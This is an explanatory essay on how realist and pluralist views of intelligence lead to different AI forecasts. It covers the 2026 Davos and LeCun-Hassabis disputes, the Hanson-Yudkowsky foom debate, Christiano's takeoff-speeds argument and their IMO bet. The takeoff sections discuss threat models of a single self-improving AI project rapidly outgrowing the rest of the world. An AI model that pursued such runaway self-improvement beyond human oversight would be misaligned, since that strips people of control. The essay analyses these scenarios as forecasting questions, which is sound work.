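# How different models of intelligence lead to different forecasts about AI

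## What a model of intelligence is and how it becomes a forecast

A model of intelligence is a set of assumptions, often unstated, about what intelligence consists of, what produces it and what it can achieve. Anyone who forecasts the course of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on one, because test results measure what present systems do, and predicting what later systems will do takes a further assumption. Experts who start from different assumptions can study the same systems and expect very different futures. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported several such forecasts from the World Economic Forum that January. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expected AI to reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence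 (AGI) in five to ten years. AGI has many definitions but usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that large language models, the technology behind all the leading AI systems, would never reach humanlike intelligence.

A month earlier LeCun and Hassabis had argued in public about whether general intelligence exists, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he said people play chess badly because the brain lacks the memory to search broadly through possible moves. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.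 He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is general because its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and today's large AI models as approximate versions of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer. He was more impressed that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess than concerned that it plays the game imperfectly.

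Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They called the brain's likeness to a Turing machine "far from an obvious fact", but argued that even if the likeness holds, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Hassabis judged generality by what a system could learn with unlimited resources, and LeCun by what it can do with limited ones. The choice of test affects what one expects of AI. If brains and large AI models are both general learners, a model that falls short of a person may need only more, or better versions, of what it already has. But if every intelligence is a collection of specialized skills, a model's success with language gives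 little reason to expect success at physical tasks such as cooking.

### One capacity or many

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) call the two ends of this disagreement intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is one general capacity, constituted by the same computational process wherever it occurs. They also hold that science can discover this process and that systems can be ranked by how well they approximate it. Pluralists reject all of these claims and hold that intelligence is many context-dependent capacities with no common measure.

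Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave realism a mathematical form in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Oldenburg and colleagues write as

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ · V_μ^π, summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, and E contains every computable environment, meaning every world that a program could simulate. V_μ^π is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and the weight w_μ is how much that environment counts. The result, Υ, is a single number for any agent. Adding the scores assumes that they are amounts of the same thing, and which agent scores higher can depend on the weights. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.1 at housework, while agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, B wins by 0.55 to 0.50. With a weight of 0.7 on chess and 0.3 on housework, A wins by 0.66 to 0.53.

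Pluralists can point to desert ants, which find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method suits featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists can reply that ants and humans have different solutions to the same underlying problem, finding a path under uncertainty. Pluralists answer that observers impose the description "path planning" afterwards, and that different bodies in different surroundings face different problems. A forecaster can leave this dispute open, because the forecast depends on whether skill in one setting tends to come with skill in another, which people can observe.

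Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a continuum. A researcher may believe that one process underlies all intelligence and still test each skill separately because they lack a workable universal measure. Another may believe in many kinds of intelligence and still try to break each one down into algorithms. Benchmarks such as BIG-Bench score law, medicine and mathematics separately, then combine the scores into a single ranking. LeCun is hard to place on the continuum because he, Goldfeder and their colleagues deny that any intelligence is general but propose measuring all of them by how fast a system learns new tasks.

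Oldenburg and colleagues claim that realists and pluralists read the same results in opposite ways. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past results, that describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. Realists see the smooth improvement across very different tasks as a sign of convergence on one universal algorithm, while pluralists see it as a sign that developers have optimised their systems for the benchmarks people happened to choose. The paper's example of the realist reading is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues called the language model GPT-4 an early, incomplete AGI. Its pluralist example is *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against mistaking narrow successes for first steps towards a general goal. She borrowed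 the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of such claims to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the moon.

This pairing is weaker evidence than it looks. Mitchell published two years before the GPT-4 paper, so she cannot have been interpreting the same data. Oldenburg and colleagues also infer researchers' beliefs from their methods and interpretations rather than asking them, and a laboratory may publish a combined score only because readers want one number. Oldenburg and colleagues make a good case that a reasonable person could accept either reading, but a weaker case that a prior view of intelligence pushes people towards one or the other.

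Oldenburg and colleagues themselves raise another difficulty with pluralism. If any strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is in a given environment. This partly helps forecasting, because "when will AI read X-rays more cheaply than a radiologist?" is a better question than "when will AI be intelligent?". But a pluralist who refuses every comparison across domains cannot say whether AI as a whole is advancing quickly or slowly, and has to forecast each domain from its own record, which is often short.

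### Against a single line of progress

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the common picture in which AI advances along a single line from narrow systems through human-level AGI to superintelligence, meaning intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the same picture. They start from the point that anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence needs an ordered quantity to put on the vertical axis. (Such a prediction also needs a unit, because a ranking can show that one system is ahead of another but not that intelligence has doubled.) To construct the quantity, someone would have to list all types of cognitive task, weight them, score a system on each and combine the scores. One such scheme might give a system 3.56, and another,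 about equally plausible, would give it a very different score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep a definition close to Legg and Hutter's, the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, but they don't sum performance into a single score.

They expect AI to have "strange intelligence" rather than intelligence that can be ranked on a single line. Such a system is superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and even in its strong domains it occasionally makes errors that few people would make. Image classifiers, one of their examples, can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. One such error would rank the classifier far below people if intelligence had a single dimension, but if intelligence has many, the error shows a blind spot, comparable to people's susceptibility to optical illusions. For the same reason, success on one test doesn't prove broader ability.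 Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but at best those scores correlate with one kind of broader ability in humans, and nobody can assume that they do so in machines.

The argument is strong against precise scores but much weaker against rough ones. A system that beats another at every task ranks higher under any positive weights, so the argument doesn't rule out superintelligence, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely while the architecture of AI differs from ours. They also say that a single scale loses more information the more weakly abilities correlate. The strength of the correlation has to be measured, but if AI systems' scores on many different tests rise together, most sensible weightings will put the systems in much the same order, and an index can still support a trend line even if its decimals are arbitrary.

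### From model to forecast

A forecaster's model of intelligence affects which quantity they extrapolate, what threshold they count as arrival, how they expect the returns to further progress to change, and how they interpret failures.

A forecaster's model of intelligence affects which quantity they extrapolate. A realist can use a single curve, for a combined test score or for the computing power used in training, to predict when many abilities will arrive. A pluralist needs a curve for each domain, because rapid progress in mathematics is little evidence about household robots. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how fast a system acquires new skills, because the list of possible skills has no end. Their definition is close to that of the AI researcher François Chollet. Developers might raise a system's scores on fixed tests year after year by training it on more tasks, without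 making it learn new tasks any faster. A forecaster who tracks test scores would then see a strong trend, while one who tracks learning speed would see nothing to extrapolate.

People who agree about everything else can still forecast different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Hassabis told his Davos audience that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the most admired scientists and artists. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, had said the month before that a "minimal AGI", agents able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. The two colleagues have access to the same laboratory but named dates years apart, and their definitions may account for most of the difference. Goldfeder and colleagues sort existing definitions into eight types, by whether a system must perform tasks or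 learn them, and by whether the tasks are all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. Some people think that AI already meets one of these definitions. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on the evidence of their behaviour and conversation, and want the same standard for machines. A person's threshold can also change over time. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, said according to The Decoder that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI.

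How much each gain in capability contributes to the next is harder to see in the data. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Suppose that capability, I, starts at 1 and grows each year at a rate of 0.1 × I^a, where the exponent a expresses how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. After five years, I is 1.56 if a is 0.5, 1.65 if a is 1, and 1.78 if a is 1.5, differences that noisy measurements could easily hide. After twenty years, the first two cases have reached 4 and 7.4, and the third has grown beyond any finite value. A pluralist will object to representing capability as a single quantity, because machine design is one ability among many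 and progress in it need not carry over to the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues add that planning problems quickly become intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect breadth to be easy to achieve, while a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the problems it takes on.

At Davos, Hassabis said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and improve its long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be enough. LeCun also thought today's models would not suffice, but he saw a limit of the whole approach, since in his view a language model has no world model, no internal means of predicting what its actions will cause. Someone who thinks current systems only lack a few abilities adds a few years to the existing trend, while someone who thinks the approach itself is limited discards the trend and waits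 for a different kind of system. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Hassabis had brought his estimate for human-level AI forward to 2028 or 2029, partly because of progress with agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

A similar dispute followed the next month, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, reported this as a claim without independent verification, though Andrew Sutherland of MIT told them that he had checked the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other checks. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks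 Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that AI still could not manage level-5 driving, in which a car needs no human driver under any conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. One commenter answered that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. By Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reasoning, neither Musk nor LeCun had enough evidence, since a single success or failure does not show whether an AI's abilities are broad. LeCun made a better argument in the same post, which was that developers have billions of hours of driving data. A failure that persists through so much practice is evidence about the method of learning as well as about driving.

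### A job that needs 100 abilities

Treating intelligence as one capacity rather than many can change a forecast by years. Suppose a job needs 100 abilities, and AI acquires each at a date drawn uniformly at random from the next 20 years. If one common factor sets a single date for all 100, AI can do the whole job in year 10 on average. If the dates are independent, AI has about half the abilities by year 10 but can't do the whole job until it acquires the last one. The chance that it has any given ability by year t is t/20, so the chance that it has all 100 is (t/20)^100, and the expected date of the last one is 20 × 100/101, or about year 19.8. The chance of full automation by year 10 is one half with a common factor and about 1 in 10^30 with independent dates.

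Forecasters on both sides would give each ability even odds of arriving by year 10, but they disagree about when the first ability will arrive and when the whole set will be complete. If the dates are independent, as the pluralist assumes, the first ability arrives after about ten weeks on average, so the pluralist expects scattered effects early and complete automation late. Intermediate cases are closer to the pluralist's answer than one might guess. If the abilities fall into k groups, each with its own independent date, the job is fully automated in year 20k/(k + 1) on average.

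| Independent groups of abilities | Expected year in which AI can do the whole job |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 19.8 |

The threshold matters here too. An employer who can reorganise the work so that any 90 of the 100 abilities are enough will wait until year 17.8 in the independent case. The 20-year limit also makes the pluralist's date earlier than it might otherwise be. If a few abilities might take a century, the date of the last arrival moves towards year 100, while the date for a typical ability hardly changes.

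AI is currently strong in mathematics and weak in driving, so it plainly does not acquire every ability at once. This is compatible with realism, because a common factor could rise steadily, with each ability arriving when the factor passes the level that ability requires. Abilities would then arrive one at a time on either view. The realist would expect their order to be predictable and the pace of recent arrivals to indicate the pace of future ones, while the pluralist would expect neither.

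### Cruxes, and disagreements that data cannot settle

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute. Many important questions in an argument are not cruxes. The validity of the Riemann proof was apparently not one for LeCun, who did not dispute the mathematics and based his argument on cars and robots. It is harder to tell whether driving was a crux for him. It was if he would accept a language model that learned to drive in 20 hours as evidence of general ability, but if he would call driving one more specialism, it was only an illustration. The answer to one person's crux may not change the opponent's view, so a technique called double crux has two people look for a question whose answer would change both their views.

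Oldenburg and colleagues separate empirical disagreements, which more data could settle, from paradigmatic ones, which concern how to read the data and need philosophical examination. For example, it is an empirical question whether AI systems that improve at mathematics also improve at planning without separate training for it. More scores would not settle whether a weighted sum of the two measures anything real, so that question is paradigmatic. In practice, a single dispute often contains both kinds of disagreement. Realists and pluralists disagree about what intelligence is, but they should also disagree about the order in which AI systems will acquire abilities, as the job with 100 abilities illustrates, and evidence could help settle that second disagreement.

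One way to find out which kind of disagreement two people have is to ask them both, before the next result, what outcome would count against their views. A forecaster cannot answer if they treat every failure as a fixable gap and every fix as confirmation, or if they decide after each success that the task never required intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly mocked the second habit by remarking that as soon as a technique works, nobody calls it AI any more.

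## Yudkowsky against Hanson and Christiano on how fast AI will take off

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and how many companies or countries will share in it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about both questions in 2008 on a blog they shared. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a takeoff so sudden that one AI system outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one small system's abilities could overtake those of everyone else combined across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy.

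### Deep insights or many tools

Yudkowsky thought that general ability comes from a few deep insights into a mind's architecture, meaning how it is built. His main evidence was the human brain. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, cites his post "Hard Takeoff" for the argument that a small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees produced a huge difference in capability. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added few on the way to humans, so a chimpanzee's brain must contain most of the components of a human one. Selection also never favoured skill at nuclear physics or metallurgy, because no ancestor practised them. It favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, and their descendants' brains could also build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change to a mind's design can bring large gains in many fields at once, and that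 an AI developer might find such a change. In 2021 he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but not 10% of the impact.

Hanson explained the gap differently. As Yudkowsky (2017) recalled it in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Hanson thought humans made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge through culture. On this account, a person who grew up alone would be little better at nuclear physics than a chimpanzee, because most of the human advantage comes from knowledge passed down over thousands of generations. AI developers already live in a world where knowledge accumulates, so they would not be able to make the same gain again by improving a program's design.

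The two explanations are partly compatible. Something about human brains made culture possible, which supports Yudkowsky, but brains alone were not enough to build reactors, which supports Hanson. Yudkowsky and Hanson also used different timescales. Yudkowsky compared the ten thousand years of civilisation with the time evolution takes, so he saw the whole growth of culture as a sudden jump. To an economist, ten thousand years is a long accumulation by many people. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore can't settle how fast AI will advance unless we know which timescale applies to an AI project.

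Hanson's model of intelligence drew on experience with software. Programmers have many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. But they solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. Hanson expected a broadly capable AI to be a similar combination. It would need detailed knowledge of each field and special-purpose components, which many specialised companies would build and supply to one another. He took a similar view of innovation in general. In *How Different AGI Software*, he granted that a small, secretive team can sometimes greatly improve a product, but said that most of the value comes from many small improvements, most of which come from practice rather than theory.

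Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead quickly because he thought a few insights were enough for general ability. The team that found the last one would have a system that could do almost everything, including AI research. The system would improve itself, each improvement would help with the next, and rivals who lacked the insight would fall further behind. Hanson thought general ability needed thousands of components, more than any one team could make. A firm with a better component would win customers, but other firms would buy or copy the component, and the gain would spread. He therefore expected growth, perhaps very fast, across a whole economy, with no single project ahead of everyone else. On the continuum introduced earlier, Yudkowsky stood near the realist end and Hanson nearer the pluralist end.

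### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In April 2013 Yudkowsky published a report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", that turned the dispute into one about returns on investment. The question became how much each round of reinvestment yields when minds design better minds, as in Good's argument. He took historical episodes, including the evolution of humans, and asked what minimum return each implied.

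The equation behind the earlier example of an intelligence explosion makes the question precise:

dI/dt = c · I^a

Here I is capability, t is time in years, c sets the initial pace and a measures the returns. If I starts at 1, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − a)·c·t]^(1/(1 − a)) when a is not 1, and I = e^(c·t) when a is 1. If c is 0.1 per year, I is (1 + 0.05t)² when a is 0.5, e^(0.1t) when a is 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² when a is 1.5. In the last case, I grows without limit as t approaches 20 years.

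| Returns (a) | Year I reaches 2 | Year I reaches 4 | Year I reaches 8 | I in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20.0 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 12.9 | no finite value |

All three cases start with growth of 10% a year and differ in how the doubling time changes. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before when a is 0.5, the same time when a is 1, and 0.71 times as long when a is 1.5. Nothing real grows to infinity, so when a is 1.5, something outside the equation, such as a shortage of computing power, must eventually slow the growth.

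The exponent a also affects whether a small head start lets one project pull far ahead of its rivals, as Yudkowsky forecasts. Suppose that one project starts with a capability of 1.1 and another with 1, and that each improves only through its own capability. When a is 0.5, the leader's 10% advantage shrinks to 5% by year 20. When a is 1, it stays at 10%. When returns are high, with a at 1.5, it grows to 22% by year 10 and 51% by year 15, and by year 18 the leader is three and a half times as capable as its rival.

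This result depends on the projects keeping their improvements to themselves. If both can use every improvement as soon as either makes it, they gain the same amount each year. The gap stays at 0.1 while capability grows into the hundreds, so the lead becomes negligible even when a is 1.5. Hanson could therefore accept high returns for the economy as a whole and still reject foom, provided that knowledge leaks or firms sell it. The dispute here depends on both the size of the returns and the share of improvements that a leader can keep private.

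The chimpanzee argument addresses only part of the first crux. Reinvestment is a loop in which a better design yields more capability, and more capability yields better designs. Human evolution is evidence that a small change in design can yield a large gain in capability. It is much weaker evidence that more capability yields better designs, because early humans did not redesign their own brains. Their brains evolved by natural selection, which greater intelligence did not speed up. The exponent a describes the whole loop, so Yudkowsky needed further evidence that smarter systems would find improvements faster than the improvements became harder to find.

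### What AlphaGo Zero was evidence of

In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Hanson both commented on AlphaGo Zero, a program built by Google's laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips and used a single neural network where earlier versions had used two. It learned by playing against itself, without hand-designed features or games by human experts. It reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then.

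Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got a better player by discarding it. On Hanson's theory, such accumulated knowledge should have held back rapid gains. The developers also hadn't needed components from a large market of suppliers. Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far beyond them in about two years, even though they weren't improving their own designs. Yudkowsky added that he would not have predicted this and had lost money betting against AlphaGo's progress. He granted that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

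Hanson replied that he had always expected people to keep finding simple, powerful tools, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his view, it did not show that a few such tools would be enough for the whole economy. He also thought that, averaged over all fields, past progress had been so slow that human-level AI might take centuries at the same rate. Better evidence, he argued, would come from seeing whether the broadest and strongest systems turned out to be simple or complex.

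AlphaGo Zero had advantages that few jobs offer, including exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as its developers could run. It showed that a simple learning program can surpass centuries of human knowledge in a field, but it is weak evidence about fields where practice is slow or expensive. It is also unclear how much the original AlphaGo surprised forecasters. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given it a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader who checked two public forecasting sites found 65% on one and 64% on the other just before the match, though Yudkowsky may have had another source in mind.

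One reader who leaned towards Hanson said he would move strongly towards Yudkowsky if scientists came to agree that the human brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems became steadily more capable over many years without becoming more complex. Language models partly met the second condition. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo thought that much of what Yudkowsky had written about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had built them with a simple, standard architecture and a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for the task.

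Language models have simple architectures, as Yudkowsky expected. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, they depend on accumulated human knowledge, as Hanson expected, because they learn from an enormous body of human writing. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, since systems needed so little architectural complexity and improved so fast with more computing power. But he softened his forecast, concluding that if developers could reach human level or somewhat beyond by scaling alone, without AI that improves itself, the world might spend some time with AI that was very capable but not yet superintelligent.

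### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection to foom in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He agreed that AI would become overwhelmingly powerful, and disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what would happen just before that. He also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and over eight years before it first doubles within two.

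"Slow" is a misleading word here. AI Impacts, a research group, compares Christiano's test with the categories of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four preceding years, and then by 101%. Output grows by 122% over those four years, so this takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's test, even though the economy was growing by only 11% a year three years before the one-year doubling. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first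 one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by about 26% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as large an impact. He therefore expected AI that makes the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to come before AI that makes it grow by 100%, with years rather than months between the two. He thought the history of technology supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

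Humans and chimpanzees look like another exception, and Christiano called them the best argument on the other side. He answered with what *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls the changing selection pressures argument. Evolution did not select chimpanzees mainly for using technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so a simple change that would make them far better at those things could have gone unselected for a long time. AI developers do want useful systems, so Christiano expects them to make any large, easy improvement in usefulness as soon as they can.

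Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021. He said that Christiano had explained why evolution might have skipped useful intermediate minds, but had not shown that such minds exist. He argued that evolution's success with humans shows that at least one small change in design can bring a large gain, and that AI developers may find that change too. He also questioned whether having most of the ideas behind a technology brings a similar share of its impact. He said that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas was now worth 10% as much as Amazon, and that no cryptocurrency built on most of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions a year before Bitcoin.

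Yudkowsky's clearest example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, k, the number of new neutrons per old one. If k is 0.999, about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, the number has grown about 22,000-fold. A 0.2% difference in k therefore separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing. One could point to an earlier pile that was almost critical, but it had existed only an hour before. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would have a similar threshold.

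Christiano's picture differs from the pile in that human researchers already improve AI every year. In his picture, AI adds to their progress and overtakes people at about the time when it contributes as much as they do. The equivalent in physics is a pile with a steady outside source of neutrons. Below the threshold, the pile's output settles at 1/(1 − k) times that of the source, which is 10 times at k = 0.9 and 100 times at k = 0.99. Observers would see the output climb well before the chain reaction sustained itself. How much warning they get depends on how quickly the builders raise k from 0.9 to 1, and neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano could derive that from the nature of intelligence.

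Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the returns to reinvestment than they seemed to. Christiano said that AI might first double the speed of all AI research, double it again six months later, and then again three months after that. Doubling times that halve at each step correspond to a = 2 in the equation above, which is well inside the explosive range. He rejected foom because he expected the explosion to begin from a large, well-funded field. He argued that years before any system could take off in a day, another would have been able to take off in a month, and would have done so.

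This made investment a central question. Christiano believed that by the time powerful AI arrived, developers would have spent trillions of dollars and tried every promising approach, so a newcomer could not make a large advance cheaply. He thought AlphaGo's jump over earlier Go programs was to be expected, because a large laboratory had entered a field where lone programmers had set the pace. Yudkowsky thought that important inventions often come from approaches that few people are investing in, as the Wright brothers' aircraft did. Someone might spend $1 billion on the approach that mattered before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He conceded that powerful AI could instead come from an industry full of competitors, but refused to treat that as the default.

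### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky claimed credit for surprises such as AlphaGo without having predicted them, and asked him to predict something. The two tried to find suitable predictions in that conversation and in others that November. They expected very different futures, but found few predictions about the next few years on which they disagreed.

Christiano measured takeoff by economic growth because he expected AI to become steadily more valuable in one industry after another. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the end, since he thought regulation and institutional habit would keep even very capable AI from changing the economy much. For example, AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but approval would still take far longer. Neither years of little economic effect from AI nor a powerful prototype with no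 earlier commercial version would surprise him. Christiano remarked that this view removed most of the disagreements they could easily bet on.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also could not agree on how to measure progress in AI itself. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires as methods improve, or how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. For Go, he proposed measuring the annual rise in Elo rating, the standard score of playing strength. Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis of a graph of "real" AI progress could be, and doubted that what Christiano could measure was what mattered.

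Yudkowsky also spread his probability widely. When he and Christiano discussed Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer code, Christiano guessed that it would initially earn less than $10 million a year and that its value would then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and most programmers adopted it. He was willing to bet against Christiano's smooth curve. Christiano declined those terms because a product that failed to earn money would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and only a large jump in value would count against his view. A person with a wide forecast seldom suffers a clear defeat but should lose a little credit each time the narrower forecast comes true, and it takes many questions for these losses to add up.

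The largest obstacle to a bet was that Yudkowsky's most distinctive prediction was the end of the world. He named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the end and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano did not expect the $10 trillion either, at least not until people had faced the main dangers of AI. He was happy to bet on growth, and suggested that Yudkowsky could win if, for example, output rose by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. But Yudkowsky could collect only shortly before the world ended, when the money would be of little use to him.

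### The Olympiad bet

They finally settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The IMO Grand Challenge was a proposal to build an AI that could win a gold medal there. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled the figure and said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and arrived at 8%.

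*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of a bet for reputation rather than money. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) would win gold there in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky did not accept the Challenge's further requirement that the developers release the system publicly before the contest. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number 6, but Yudkowsky made no matching forecast. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure for a gold medal as exactly 16%.

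Christiano was unsure how much the result would matter. He said it would test his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and would bear little on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated mathematics. Even so, if he lost, he planned to raise his probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A former contestant who had helped judge a similar competition pointed out another weakness. Some years' problems suit computers, and in 2015 a program designed for certain types of problem might have scored 35 points without broad mathematical ability. Christiano agreed that an AI with four attempts might well get one easy year, which was why he had given it an 8% chance of winning gold and only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

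In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof independently and agreed on the scores. OpenAI said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, as quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that Google followed the next Monday. A version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think earned the same score on the same five problems, a result Willison (2025) described as official in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

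The wording of the bet left room for argument. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had required an AI built before the contest. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. On a copy of that market, he explained that a long delay after the contest would worry him, because developers might adjust a system once they had seen the problems. The market resolved to yes, and a reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reported that Christiano had confirmed it.

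Yudkowsky had won, but the size of his win depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave. Here it is 16/8, or 2, which Christiano called one bit of credit. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, an eighth of a bit. An observer multiplies the odds they had given to Yudkowsky's view by 2:

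| Probability of Yudkowsky's view before | Probability after |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 86% |

Someone who began at 10% would need seven independent wins of this size to pass 90%. Christiano's planned revisions were about as large, since moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds and moving from 30% to 50% multiplies them by 2.3.

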